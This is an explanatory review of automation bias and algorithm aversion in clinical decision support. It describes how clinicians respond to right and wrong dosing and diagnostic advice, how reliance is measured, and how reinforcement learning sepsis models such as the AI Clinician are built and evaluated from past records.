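# Automation bias and clinical judgement in dosing and treatment decisions

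## What dosing software tells a clinician, and how reliance on it is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a dose, a risk score, an alert or a ranked list of treatments. Many clinicians encounter it in electronic prescribing systems, which check each order and warn of problems such as drug interactions. Newer systems use machine learning to propose the treatment itself. The clinician usually still makes the decision, so the patient's outcome depends on both the quality of the advice and how the clinician responds to it.

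Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over available information that contradicts it, which can lead clinicians to accept wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount algorithmic advice that is better than one's own judgement. Both can harm patients, and a remedy for one may well make the other worse.

### What appears on the screen

A dosing calculator typically shows a single figure, such as 0.20 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram of body weight per minute. (Norepinephrine is a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels.) When software gives a range instead, such as 0.15 to 0.25, the doctor chooses the dose within it. A risk score, such as a 30% predicted chance of death, is a reason for concern but does not specify a treatment, so nearly the whole decision is left to the doctor. Alerts appear only when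 a rule or model detects a problem, so a doctor may take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

Language models add free-text recommendations that come with reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a plausible worry that fluent, assured prose may convey more confidence than the output deserves. None of the studies in the review tested this directly.

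One model can feed several of these displays. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) showed physicians the same model's output in different ways. Some saw one recommended treatment. Others saw the two or three treatments with the lowest predicted risk of death, as options to consider, and others saw only the one to three worst, as options to avoid. How much thinking a display leaves to the doctor is therefore a design choice, separate from how good the model is.

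In the United States, regulation also affects whether software offers one recommendation or several. In 2016 Congress removed certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exemption. Drug interaction alerts and prioritised lists of treatments usually qualify if they meet the other conditions, according to the CITI Program, which provides research training. The 2022 version of the guidance seemed to require a list of options. The agency will now tolerate a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). American clinicians may well see more single recommendations as a result.

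### From the chart to the vein

Sivaraman and colleagues tested a system that recommends vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. The system first takes in the patient's demographics, other illnesses, charted observations, drugs and earlier treatment, and condenses them into four-hour blocks. At this stage, a nurse or doctor can correct a mistyped weight or replace a faulty sensor. If nobody does, the mistake goes into the dose calculation.

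The model then finds the past patients who most resemble this one and estimates the risk of death in hospital under each of twelve treatment plans. The plans form a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. The model recommends the plan with the lowest estimated risk. Nobody at the bedside takes part in this stage. The developers settled it beforehand, when they chose which patients the model would learn from, what outcome it would minimise and how coarsely to divide the doses.

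The doctor reads the recommendation and accepts, ignores or changes it. Entering the order can set off a further check. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated prescribing system that showed an alert when the user entered a problematic prescription. The user could open a drug reference, withdraw the drug, or override the alert and type a reason. An override is a clinician's decision to depart from a recommendation or dismiss an alert. In a real hospital, a pharmacist may then review the order, and a nurse programs the pump and adjusts the rate as the blood pressure responds. Either can stop a bad dose, but they see a finished order, and a dose that is wrong for this patient yet within the usual range will look much like any other.

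The decision therefore depends mostly on how the doctor reads the recommendation. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's job as changing from decision-maker to reviewer, with the clinician as the final filter. In a review of complacency in medicine, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) doubt that clinicians can always act as that filter. They argue that if no human could assess the factors behind a recommendation within a reasonable clinical time frame, the software has made the decision, whatever the vendor calls it. They call this decision substitution.

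### Right and wrong advice, followed or not

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Crossing those two facts gives four outcomes.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician departs from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance, which algorithm aversion can cause |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: a commission error | Appropriate reliance |

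A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the software. An omission error is failing to act because the software gave no prompt, as when no alert appears and a prescriber misses a dangerous drug interaction. The table can include omission errors if a missing alert is treated as advice that no action is needed.

Automation bias is one explanation for the errors clinicians make with dosing software. A tired doctor working without the software also misses drug interactions. To attribute missed interactions to the software, a researcher has to show that people miss more with it than without it.

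### An idea from the cockpit

Psychologists working with NASA made that comparison in the 1990s, when airliners were getting computers that detected faults and displayed instructions for pilots. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, described an experiment in which 80 undergraduates did a simplified flight task. They tracked a target, watched gauges and reported their position at points on a map. Half had an automated aid that flagged events and recommended responses. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

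Over 100 events, the aid failed to flag six that it should have. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had worked only from the gauges throughout missed 0.18. The aid also gave six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students who used the aid made these errors even though they underestimated its reliability, guessing about 81% when it was 94%.

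Although the aid created a new kind of error, it was still worth having, at least when judged by total correct responses. The same students got 88.67 out of 100 right, against 83.68 for the group without the aid.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots and defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors that arise when people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly seeking and processing information. Medical researchers later adopted this definition, but it includes a cause, skipped checking, that does not apply to everyone who makes these errors. Lyell and colleagues note that some people in human-factors experiments looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as looking but not seeing. An instruction to double-check might help people who skip the check, but it is harder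 to see how it would help those who have already looked.

Other researchers were just as concerned about people refusing to use machines. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Lee and See's (2004) example of misuse in *Trust in Automation* was the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Their example of disuse was paper mills whose operators rejected automated controllers. Lee and See proposed designing for appropriate reliance. A related term, automation complacency, means poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails.

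*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review centred on health care, covered 74 papers and found the effect fairly robust across fields, according to the legal study *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found the bias even when people had a single task, typically in diagnosis, where checking the machine's answer was hard. Human-factors specialists had tended to think it arose only when people did several tasks at once. The finding matters for dosing because a doctor with no other task may still have no quick way to verify a computed dose. However, few of the studies in that review reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

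### Counting reliance, and the weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance, how often people agree with the software, is a poor one because a doctor who would have chosen the same dose anyway has not relied on the software. Trust questionnaires are no substitute, since people can say they trust a system without being able to tell its good advice from its bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 had participants answer alone, then see the advice and choose whether to revise their answer. Researchers can use the first answer to see what the advice changed.

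Two ratios measure how people rely on advice after giving a first answer of their own. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their answer. In an invented example, a doctor who switches in 12 of 20 cases of the first kind and keeps her answer in 7 of 10 of the second scores 0.6 and 0.7. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) used both ratios in a study where lay people chose between a cold, influenza and dengue.

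Neither ratio covers the case in which a doctor starts with a wrong dose, sees a wrong recommendation, and ends on the right dose. This can hardly happen when choosing between two diagnoses, but it can with doses, because a poor suggestion may prompt a second look or may be close to a good one. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore sorted each choice on their treatment grid into plans the software had mentioned, plans at most one cell away, and everything else.

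For a continuous quantity like a dose, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first answer to the advice that the final answer covers. The psychology experiment *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) gives the standard formula:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Weight of advice measures how far a doctor moves from her first choice toward the advice, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she adopts it. If she first chooses a norepinephrine dose of 0.10, sees advice of 0.20 and settles on 0.15, her weight of advice is 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5.

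The formula leaves out the dose the patient needed, so a result of 0.5 can reflect a good or a bad decision. If the patient needed 0.20, the doctor discounted correct advice and gave too little. If the patient needed 0.10, she was right at first and then moved halfway towards the software's wrong dose. If the patient needed 0.15, her final dose was better than both her first answer and the software's.

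The ratio is also misleading when the first answer and the advice are close together. With a first dose of 0.19, advice of 0.20 and a final dose of 0.21, the weight of advice is 2, even though the dose barely changed. Researchers handle this by discarding cases and trimming values, and their choices affect the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, dropped rounds where the gap between the first answer and the advice was below five units, and limited every ratio to between 0 and 1. The average weight of advice for a company's AI system was then 0.38. A pooled estimate, which gives more influence to rounds with large gaps, was 0.65 for the same system. Comparing such figures across studies is risky unless the studies calculated them the same way.

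### When imperfect advice still helps

The balance between help and harm is a matter of arithmetic, and an invented example makes it plain. A clinician working alone chooses the right dose 85% of the time. Shown right advice, she is right 95% of the time. Shown wrong advice, she is right only 50% of the time. If the software is right in a proportion *p* of cases, her overall accuracy is

0.95*p* + 0.50(1 − *p*)

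Software that is right 90% of the time raises the clinician's accuracy from 85% to 90.5%. Software that is right 70% of the time lowers it to 81.5%, so she would do better without it. She breaks even when the software is right about 78% of the time.

Right advice raises the clinician's accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 35, so she breaks even when the software is right about 78% of the time. A clinician who resisted errors better could benefit from less accurate software. If she were right 70% of the time when the advice was wrong, the break-even point would fall to 60%.

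The example treats all errors as equal, but a tenfold overdose is more serious than a slightly low dose. It also assumes that accuracy is the same for all patients, which is unsafe, as results for the sepsis model show. Across 6,928 patients, Sivaraman and colleagues estimated that the model's choices were associated with better outcomes than the doctors' own. Among patients for whom the viable treatments varied widely, the estimate favoured the doctors. It was too uncertain to establish that the model was worse than the doctors for these patients, but the drop relative to other patients was statistically significant. A hospital could therefore be well above break-even on average but below it for the patients whose doctors most want help.

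### What each kind of study can show

That estimate came from a record analysis, which uses data on patients whom doctors have already treated. The method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled what the model would have chosen, and then compares outcomes. It is inexpensive, covers thousands of people and puts nobody at risk. Its weakness is that doctors may have chosen those treatments for reasons missing from the chart, such as how the patient looked. It also cannot measure reliance, because the doctors never saw the model's advice. Logs from software already in use record whether clinicians followed its advice, but usually not what dose they had in mind before seeing it, or whether the clinician or the software was right.

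In a vignette study, the same team gave 228 critical care physicians written cases, with advice on all but one. Five sepsis experts had already scored every possible treatment, so this time the researchers could tell good advice from bad and good decisions from bad. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did better than the recommendations themselves. However, the task was less realistic than bedside care, since physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case and could not see a patient's blood pressure respond to treatment. The scores also reflected the opinions of only five experts.

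Simulations test the advice in conditions closer to those of real work. Lyell and colleagues had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine fictional patients, some with correct alerts, some with none, and some with software that missed a real error and flagged a safe drug. Because every student worked under all these conditions, the researchers could show that students prescribed less well with faulty software than with none. But the experimenters decide how often the software fails, and if they set the error rate far above that of a working product, participants may behave in ways that clinicians on a ward would not. Another limitation is that in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. Their readiness to accept a machine's answer is weak evidence of how an intensive care consultant would respond.

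Only a live trial, in which researchers assign real patients, clinicians or wards to have the software or not, can show whether patients fare better with it. Janhonen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of over 100 controlled trials in which computerised decision support improved both care processes and patient outcomes. Such a trial measures the net effect, the 90.5% in the invented example, but cannot on its own separate the 95% from the 50%. Researchers also cannot deliberately show doctors wrong doses for real patients to measure those two figures.

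## What clinicians do when the advice is wrong

Researchers usually study wrong advice by planting errors in it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, found 13 studies that analysed right and wrong advice separately. Wrong advice often made participants less accurate, but they agreed with it less often than with right advice, so they could partly tell the two apart. This ability varies greatly between experiments. It is also unclear whether clinicians are worse at resisting a machine's mistakes than a colleague's.

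### Learning from patients who recover

In most of these experiments, a clinician has to spot an error in a single case. A doctor who uses the same software for months can also catch errors by noticing that patients do not turn out as the software predicted. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians can do this.

Physicians recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, took part in the experiments, and the analysis included 105 in one and 118 in another. Each physician treated 60 fictional patients who had an invented disease, using a drug still under development. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict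 how patients would respond to the drug. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label.

Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled less sensitive. As a result, six or seven more of the 30 "less sensitive" patients stayed ill than if everyone had been treated. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the less sensitive group.

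In the second experiment, the drug had no effect. 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was now 0. Physicians rated the drug 67.6 for the highly sensitive group and gave it to 78% of those patients, compared with 47.2 and 37% for the other group.

The physicians' own choices skewed the evidence they saw. In the second experiment, the average physician treated 23 or 24 highly sensitive patients, of whom about 16 recovered, but only 11 patients from the other group, of whom about eight recovered. The recovery rates were the same, but a physician who remembered successes instead of calculating rates would have remembered twice as many among the highly sensitive patients, the group the AI favoured. The average physician also left only six or seven patients in that group untreated, and so had few chances to see that such patients recover without treatment.

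Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians accepted the label by default, used the drug where they expected it to work, and then credited it with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Psychologists call that last step a causal illusion. The ratings fit this account fairly well. In both experiments, ratings for the highly sensitive group were close to 70, and 70% of treated patients recovered. A physician who ignored the untreated patients would give a rating of 70.

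The first experiment is weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it looks, because the average physician treated only about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, too few to rule out a true difference of 20 percentage points between the two groups. A physician who assumed the developers had tested the system on thousands of patients could reasonably keep believing the label. The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because even small samples were enough to show that the drug was less effective than they thought.

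Physicians rated the AI's reliability only in the first experiment, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5, between neutral and somewhat reliable. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how closely their treatment followed the labels, so asking physicians what they thought of the AI would not have identified the ones it misled.

These physicians had no patient histories, no prior knowledge of the disease, and no information in the instructions about whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been sensible in those conditions. A doctor who knew the drug would have had more reasons to question the label.

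### Missed prescribing errors and false alarms

Lyell and colleagues counted omission and commission errors separately in their electronic prescribing experiment, although it is nearly a decade old and its participants were medical students. The list for each patient included one drug that the student should not have prescribed, and the faulty software missed it. A pharmacist judged one of these nine errors potentially lethal and five serious.

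| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed the dangerous prescription (omission error)** | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| **Withheld a safe drug (commission error)** | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The researchers had warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always double-check alerts in the drug reference. Some did, and students who overrode a false alert often wrote that the reference listed no such interaction. But most students withheld the safe drug.

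How accurate the software must be to break even depends heavily on which error a hospital counts. If students kept responding to right and wrong alerts as they did here, software that caught the dangerous drug only 41% of the time would leave them missing no more errors than they did unaided, because they missed about half without it. For safe drugs, the software would have to be right about 96% of the time. Unaided students rarely withheld a safe drug, so alerts could hardly improve on that and could easily make it worse.

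Interruptions and longer cases had no detectable effect on automation bias. The longer cases may not have been much harder, because students without alerts missed about half of the errors in both short and long cases.

### Wrong diagnoses

Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

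*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that reading the recommendations was optional and that about 70% of participants in each group did so. Three physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group they were in. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group given sound advice and 73.3% in the group given advice with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

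Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the planted errors lowered scores by about 23 points in each of the other three. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial does not show that training is useless, because it had no untrained group. The same team has since tested nudges as a remedy, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

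An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) produced much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They believed that the suggested classifications came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

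Both figures come from readings with advice, so the drop reflects both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones. A 2026 eye-tracking study in the same review compared readers with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases, some containing cancers that the AI had failed to mark. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. These professional readers made the same kind of omission errors that Lyell and colleagues found in students. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and a deliberately high rate of AI errors.

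### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, object that the trial by Qazi and colleagues shows the effect of false information from any source and does not establish a bias towards machines. The trial cannot rule this out, because both groups had advice from ChatGPT and only its accuracy differed. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis stated confidently may well do worse whether it came from software, a textbook or a senior colleague.

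To tell whether physicians are swayed by AI in particular or by advice from any source, a researcher would need to give some physicians wrong advice attributed to a human and others the same advice attributed to AI. If the first group followed it less often, the AI label would have some extra influence. A third group, given no advice, would show how often physicians make the same mistake on their own.

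Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already run the first of these comparisons. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had produced all the suggestions, and each participant saw six that were right and two that were wrong. Half the participants read that the advice came from an AI system, and the other half read that it came from an experienced radiologist.

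Wrong advice made both radiologists and other physicians much less accurate, and labelling the advice as machine-produced made no significant difference. Radiologists rated advice as poorer in quality when they thought it came from a machine, but they still followed it. Among the radiologists, 28% got both cases with wrong advice wrong, and another 28% got both right. The other physicians did worse, with 42% wrong on both and 17% right on both.

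This is good support for the objection but does not settle it. Each person saw only two wrong suggestions, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the label. It also predates the spread of chatbots, and a doctor who now uses one every day may react to the word "AI" differently. The study did not include physicians without advice, so some of those who got both cases wrong might have done so without the suggestions.

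In a non-medical experiment, *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, 370 students assessed job applicants. They scored an average of 70.4% with advice labelled as human, 67.4% with advice labelled as AI and 68.2% with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. Across both labels, students scored 72.7% when the advice was correct and 57.6% when it was incorrect, well below the students who had no advice. Earlier versions of the drug experiments also suggest that the mistakes may not depend on the AI label. Vinas and colleagues had run them with members of the public without describing the classification as the work of an AI, and those participants made the same mistakes.

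There is little evidence so far that clinicians follow wrong advice specifically because it comes from a machine. They do show automation bias, but they seem to defer to people in much the same way. Training clinicians on the weaknesses of AI would not address a general readiness to accept advice.

Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually ask a colleague for advice after reviewing the case themselves, whereas software may show its answer first. A faulty model can also affect far more patients than a mistaken colleague, because it can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

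### Why one study finds 7% and another finds most

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports automation bias in only about 7% of decisions. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with predictions from a working AI model. A sample needs at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, a test that can guide cancer treatment. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

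In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of the cutoff followed the AI to the wrong side, and in 29 others an expert followed it from the wrong side to the correct one. The AI still brought estimates closer to the true percentage on average, so a tool can reduce the average error and yet do more harm than good in the cases where it changes the decision. Some of the 38 changes might have happened without AI, since experts who repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks do not always agree with themselves, and the study had no group that repeated the task unaided.

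The 7% figure is less reassuring than it looks beside the mammography results, because the denominators differ. It is a share of all decisions, including the many in which this kind of error was impossible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swedish experiment on ear infections. In it, 259 primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed 21 images of eardrums, first without advice and then with advice from an invented AI. The advice was wrong for three images, and on those images participants changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one 174 times.

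| Decisions counted | Number | Share in which a wrong AI preceded the loss of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 5,439 | 3% |
| Decisions with wrong advice | 777 | 22% |
| Decisions with wrong advice and a right first answer | 322 | 54% |

The 54% figure is the best measure of susceptibility because it covers only decisions in which the participant started with the right answer. It corresponds to a relative self-reliance of 0.46. The figure includes some ordinary wavering, since participants switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one 9% of the time even when the AI agreed with them. The gap between 9% and 54% is a fairer estimate of the AI's influence, but it is still rough because people probably waver more on hard images.

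The 3% figure, by contrast, depends mostly on how often the researchers made the AI wrong. If the AI had been wrong once in 100 images and participants had been equally susceptible, it would have misled them in about 0.2% of decisions. That might be acceptable, since overall accuracy in this experiment rose from 64% to 75% with the AI.

Planted errors are usually far more common than that. The advice was wrong in one in seven of Hedman's images, a quarter of Gaube's X-rays and half of the cases in Qazi's second group. It is hard to know which way this distorts the results. Participants who see frequent errors may become suspicious, in which case the experiments understate how susceptible clinicians are to a rare one. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which highly accurate automation made people worse at noticing its failures. If so, improving a product would reduce errors but make clinicians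 less likely to catch those that remained.

The difficulty of the case also matters. In the ear study, participants working without advice were right about 41% of the images that the AI got wrong, compared with 67% of the others. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy on the first group from 41% to 25%. In the X-ray experiment, some of the largest gaps in performance between right and wrong advice occurred when the abnormality was in a place that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart. Someone who would have struggled without advice has little basis for rejecting a wrong suggestion. The form of the answer may also matter, because a doctor choosing a dose can move part of the way towards the advice, as experiments on sepsis treatment allow.

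Experience gives some protection, but the amount varies between studies. In the two image studies that reported results by seniority, it reduced the rate of wrong answers after bad advice by less than half. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In the ear study, wrong advice lowered accuracy from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of experience, and from 35% to 17% among medical students. The experienced doctors ended up with more correct answers mainly because they had started with more. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists gave the AI's prediction less weight.

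The researchers also tested time pressure, using a ten-second countdown. The frequency of automation bias stayed at about 7%, but the mistakes were larger. When pathologists followed the AI to the wrong side of the cutoff, their estimates were off by 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it.

The content of the wrong advice may also matter. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 preprint on neurocritical care, which found that physicians made harmful choices far more often when someone had deliberately steered the AI's advice towards those choices.

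No patient could come to harm in any of these experiments, so participants may have checked less carefully than they would at work. But an older finding on electrocardiograms suggests that real consequences do not remove the problem. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, recounts that clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The acceptance rate of a quarter is comparable to the ear study's 22% for all decisions with wrong advice.

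## Fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis: how doctors revise a recommended dose

A doctor treating sepsis in intensive care must decide every few hours how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor to give. Both can raise blood pressure, and too much or too little of either can be fatal. Researchers have studied how doctors respond to a computed dose more closely for these treatments than for most others.

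One written case that Sivaraman and colleagues gave physicians shows why the decision is hard. A previously healthy 63-year-old woman arrives in intensive care with sepsis from a kidney infection. She has already had a litre of fluid, but her blood pressure is only 71/53. She is slightly breathless, and faint crackles at the base of her lungs may mean fluid is collecting there. Her blood results are not back yet. The doctor could give more fluid, start a vasopressor, do both, or give some fluid and start the drug only if her blood pressure does not respond.

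Clinical trials have not settled how best to use fluids and blood-pressure drugs (vasopressors) in sepsis. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute over the long-standing advice to start with 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult. Critics argue that many patients with septic shock are not short of fluid and that the extra fluid can damage blood vessels and make tissues swell. Yet in one intensive care trial, giving less fluid did not reduce deaths. In an emergency department trial, death rates were similar whether doctors gave less fluid and started vasopressors earlier or gave fluid more freely. In a later trial, doctors gave fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it, and those patients needed organ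 support for less time.

Doctors' choices vary widely when there is no agreed right dose. When Sivaraman and colleagues offered physicians 14 to 16 possible plans per case and no advice, the physicians together chose an average of 7.7 different plans for the same patient. Wrong advice is therefore harder to define than in the diagnostic experiments, where researchers knew the right answer. Studies of sepsis dosing have to either rely on expert opinion or use doses so extreme that few doctors would defend them.

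### How a model learns doses from old records

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The system used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which series of actions leads to the best eventual result. This suits sepsis because a dose that raises blood pressure within hours may still leave the patient worse off a week later.

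The team used the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They extracted 48 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and drugs already given, and summarised them in four-hour blocks. An algorithm then grouped similar blocks into 750 clusters, each representing a "state" that a patient could be in.

The researchers also divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, the lowest being none. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor made a grid of 25 possible treatments. For each state and treatment, the program counted how often patients moved to each other state over the next four hours. A patient who was alive after 90 days earned a reward of +100, and one who died a penalty of −100. The program could then calculate the value of a treatment:

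Q(s, a) = the sum, over every possible next state s′, of P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

Here, s is the patient's current state and a is the treatment. P is the chance of moving to state s′, R is any reward or penalty on arrival, and V is the value of being in that state. Multiplying by 0.99 makes a distant reward count slightly less than an immediate one.

The program started with a random treatment for every state, calculated the values, and switched each state to its highest-valued treatment. Switching changed the values, so the program kept recalculating and switching until the treatments stopped changing. The resulting rule, which assigns a treatment to every state, is called a policy.

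The team left out transitions seen fewer than five times, so the AI Clinician could recommend only treatments that doctors had already used fairly often, which made bizarre doses less likely. The model was also "memoryless", meaning that it recommended the same treatment for two patients in the same state even if one had been improving for a day and the other getting worse, unless the recorded variables captured the difference.

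The developers then applied the policy to 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. It generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

The newer model that Sivaraman and colleagues tested estimates risk from hospital deaths among the 100 most similar past cases, which is simpler than calculating values through a chain of future states. With twelve possible plans, that averages about eight cases per plan. One extra death among eight raises the estimated risk by more than 12 percentage points, so a plan may have the lowest estimate by chance.

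### Why a good score on past records is weak evidence

The AI Clinician's developers could not safely try its doses on patients, so they estimated from records what would have happened. They used weighted importance sampling, the same method that Sivaraman and colleagues later used. Each patient gets a weight *w*, found by multiplying together one ratio for every four-hour block:

(probability that the model would choose the treatment given) / (probability that the doctors would choose it)

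If G is the patient's total reward, the estimated value of the model's policy is a weighted average:

value = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The weights are larger for patients whose doctors treated them as the model recommended. Dividing by the probability that doctors would give a treatment stops common treatments from dominating just because they are common.

On a scale from −100 to +100, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. But the estimate can depend on very few patients. A model that always picks one treatment gives every other treatment a probability of zero, so a single disagreement between doctor and model would remove a patient from the calculation. The developers avoided this by treating the model as if it chose its preferred treatment 99% of the time and something else 1% of the time. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other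 24 treatments, one disagreement still makes a patient count about 2,400 times less than if the doctor and model had agreed.

The records covered up to 72 hours, or 18 blocks. If doctors agreed with the model in 60% of blocks, independently each time, only about one patient in 10,000 would match it in all 18. Real agreement probably comes in runs, so the true share would be higher, but even a database of tens of thousands of patients can yield a small effective sample. Sivaraman and colleagues limited the problem by capping the largest 0.1% of weights.

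Researchers also have to estimate from the chart how likely doctors were to choose each treatment, so unrecorded reasons for a treatment distort the weights. The developers tested the policy at other hospitals, which guards against a model fitted only to the peculiarities of one hospital. Such testing gives little protection if doctors everywhere act on the same unrecorded signs.

A second result was that patients who received close to the AI Clinician's recommended doses had the lowest mortality, and mortality rose as doses got further above or below the recommendation. However, doctors keep increasing the vasopressor when a patient fails to respond, so a dose far above the recommendation may be a sign that the patient was already dying.

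Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published more detail about the method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), partly because it connected two very different academic communities, intensive care and machine learning. The method still needed to be tested on new patients. Sivaraman's group pointed out in an earlier study of clinicians, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), that later sepsis models were also judged on past records, so reliable benchmarks were still hard to establish. Nguyen and colleagues still describe most of the evidence on individualised fluid treatment as retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses.

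### How far advice moved doctors' doses

Even a model that performed well on records would help patients only if doctors changed what they gave. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), a pilot study with three intensive care consultants, describes the difficulty of making recommendations that are close enough to normal practice to seem safe but different enough to improve care.

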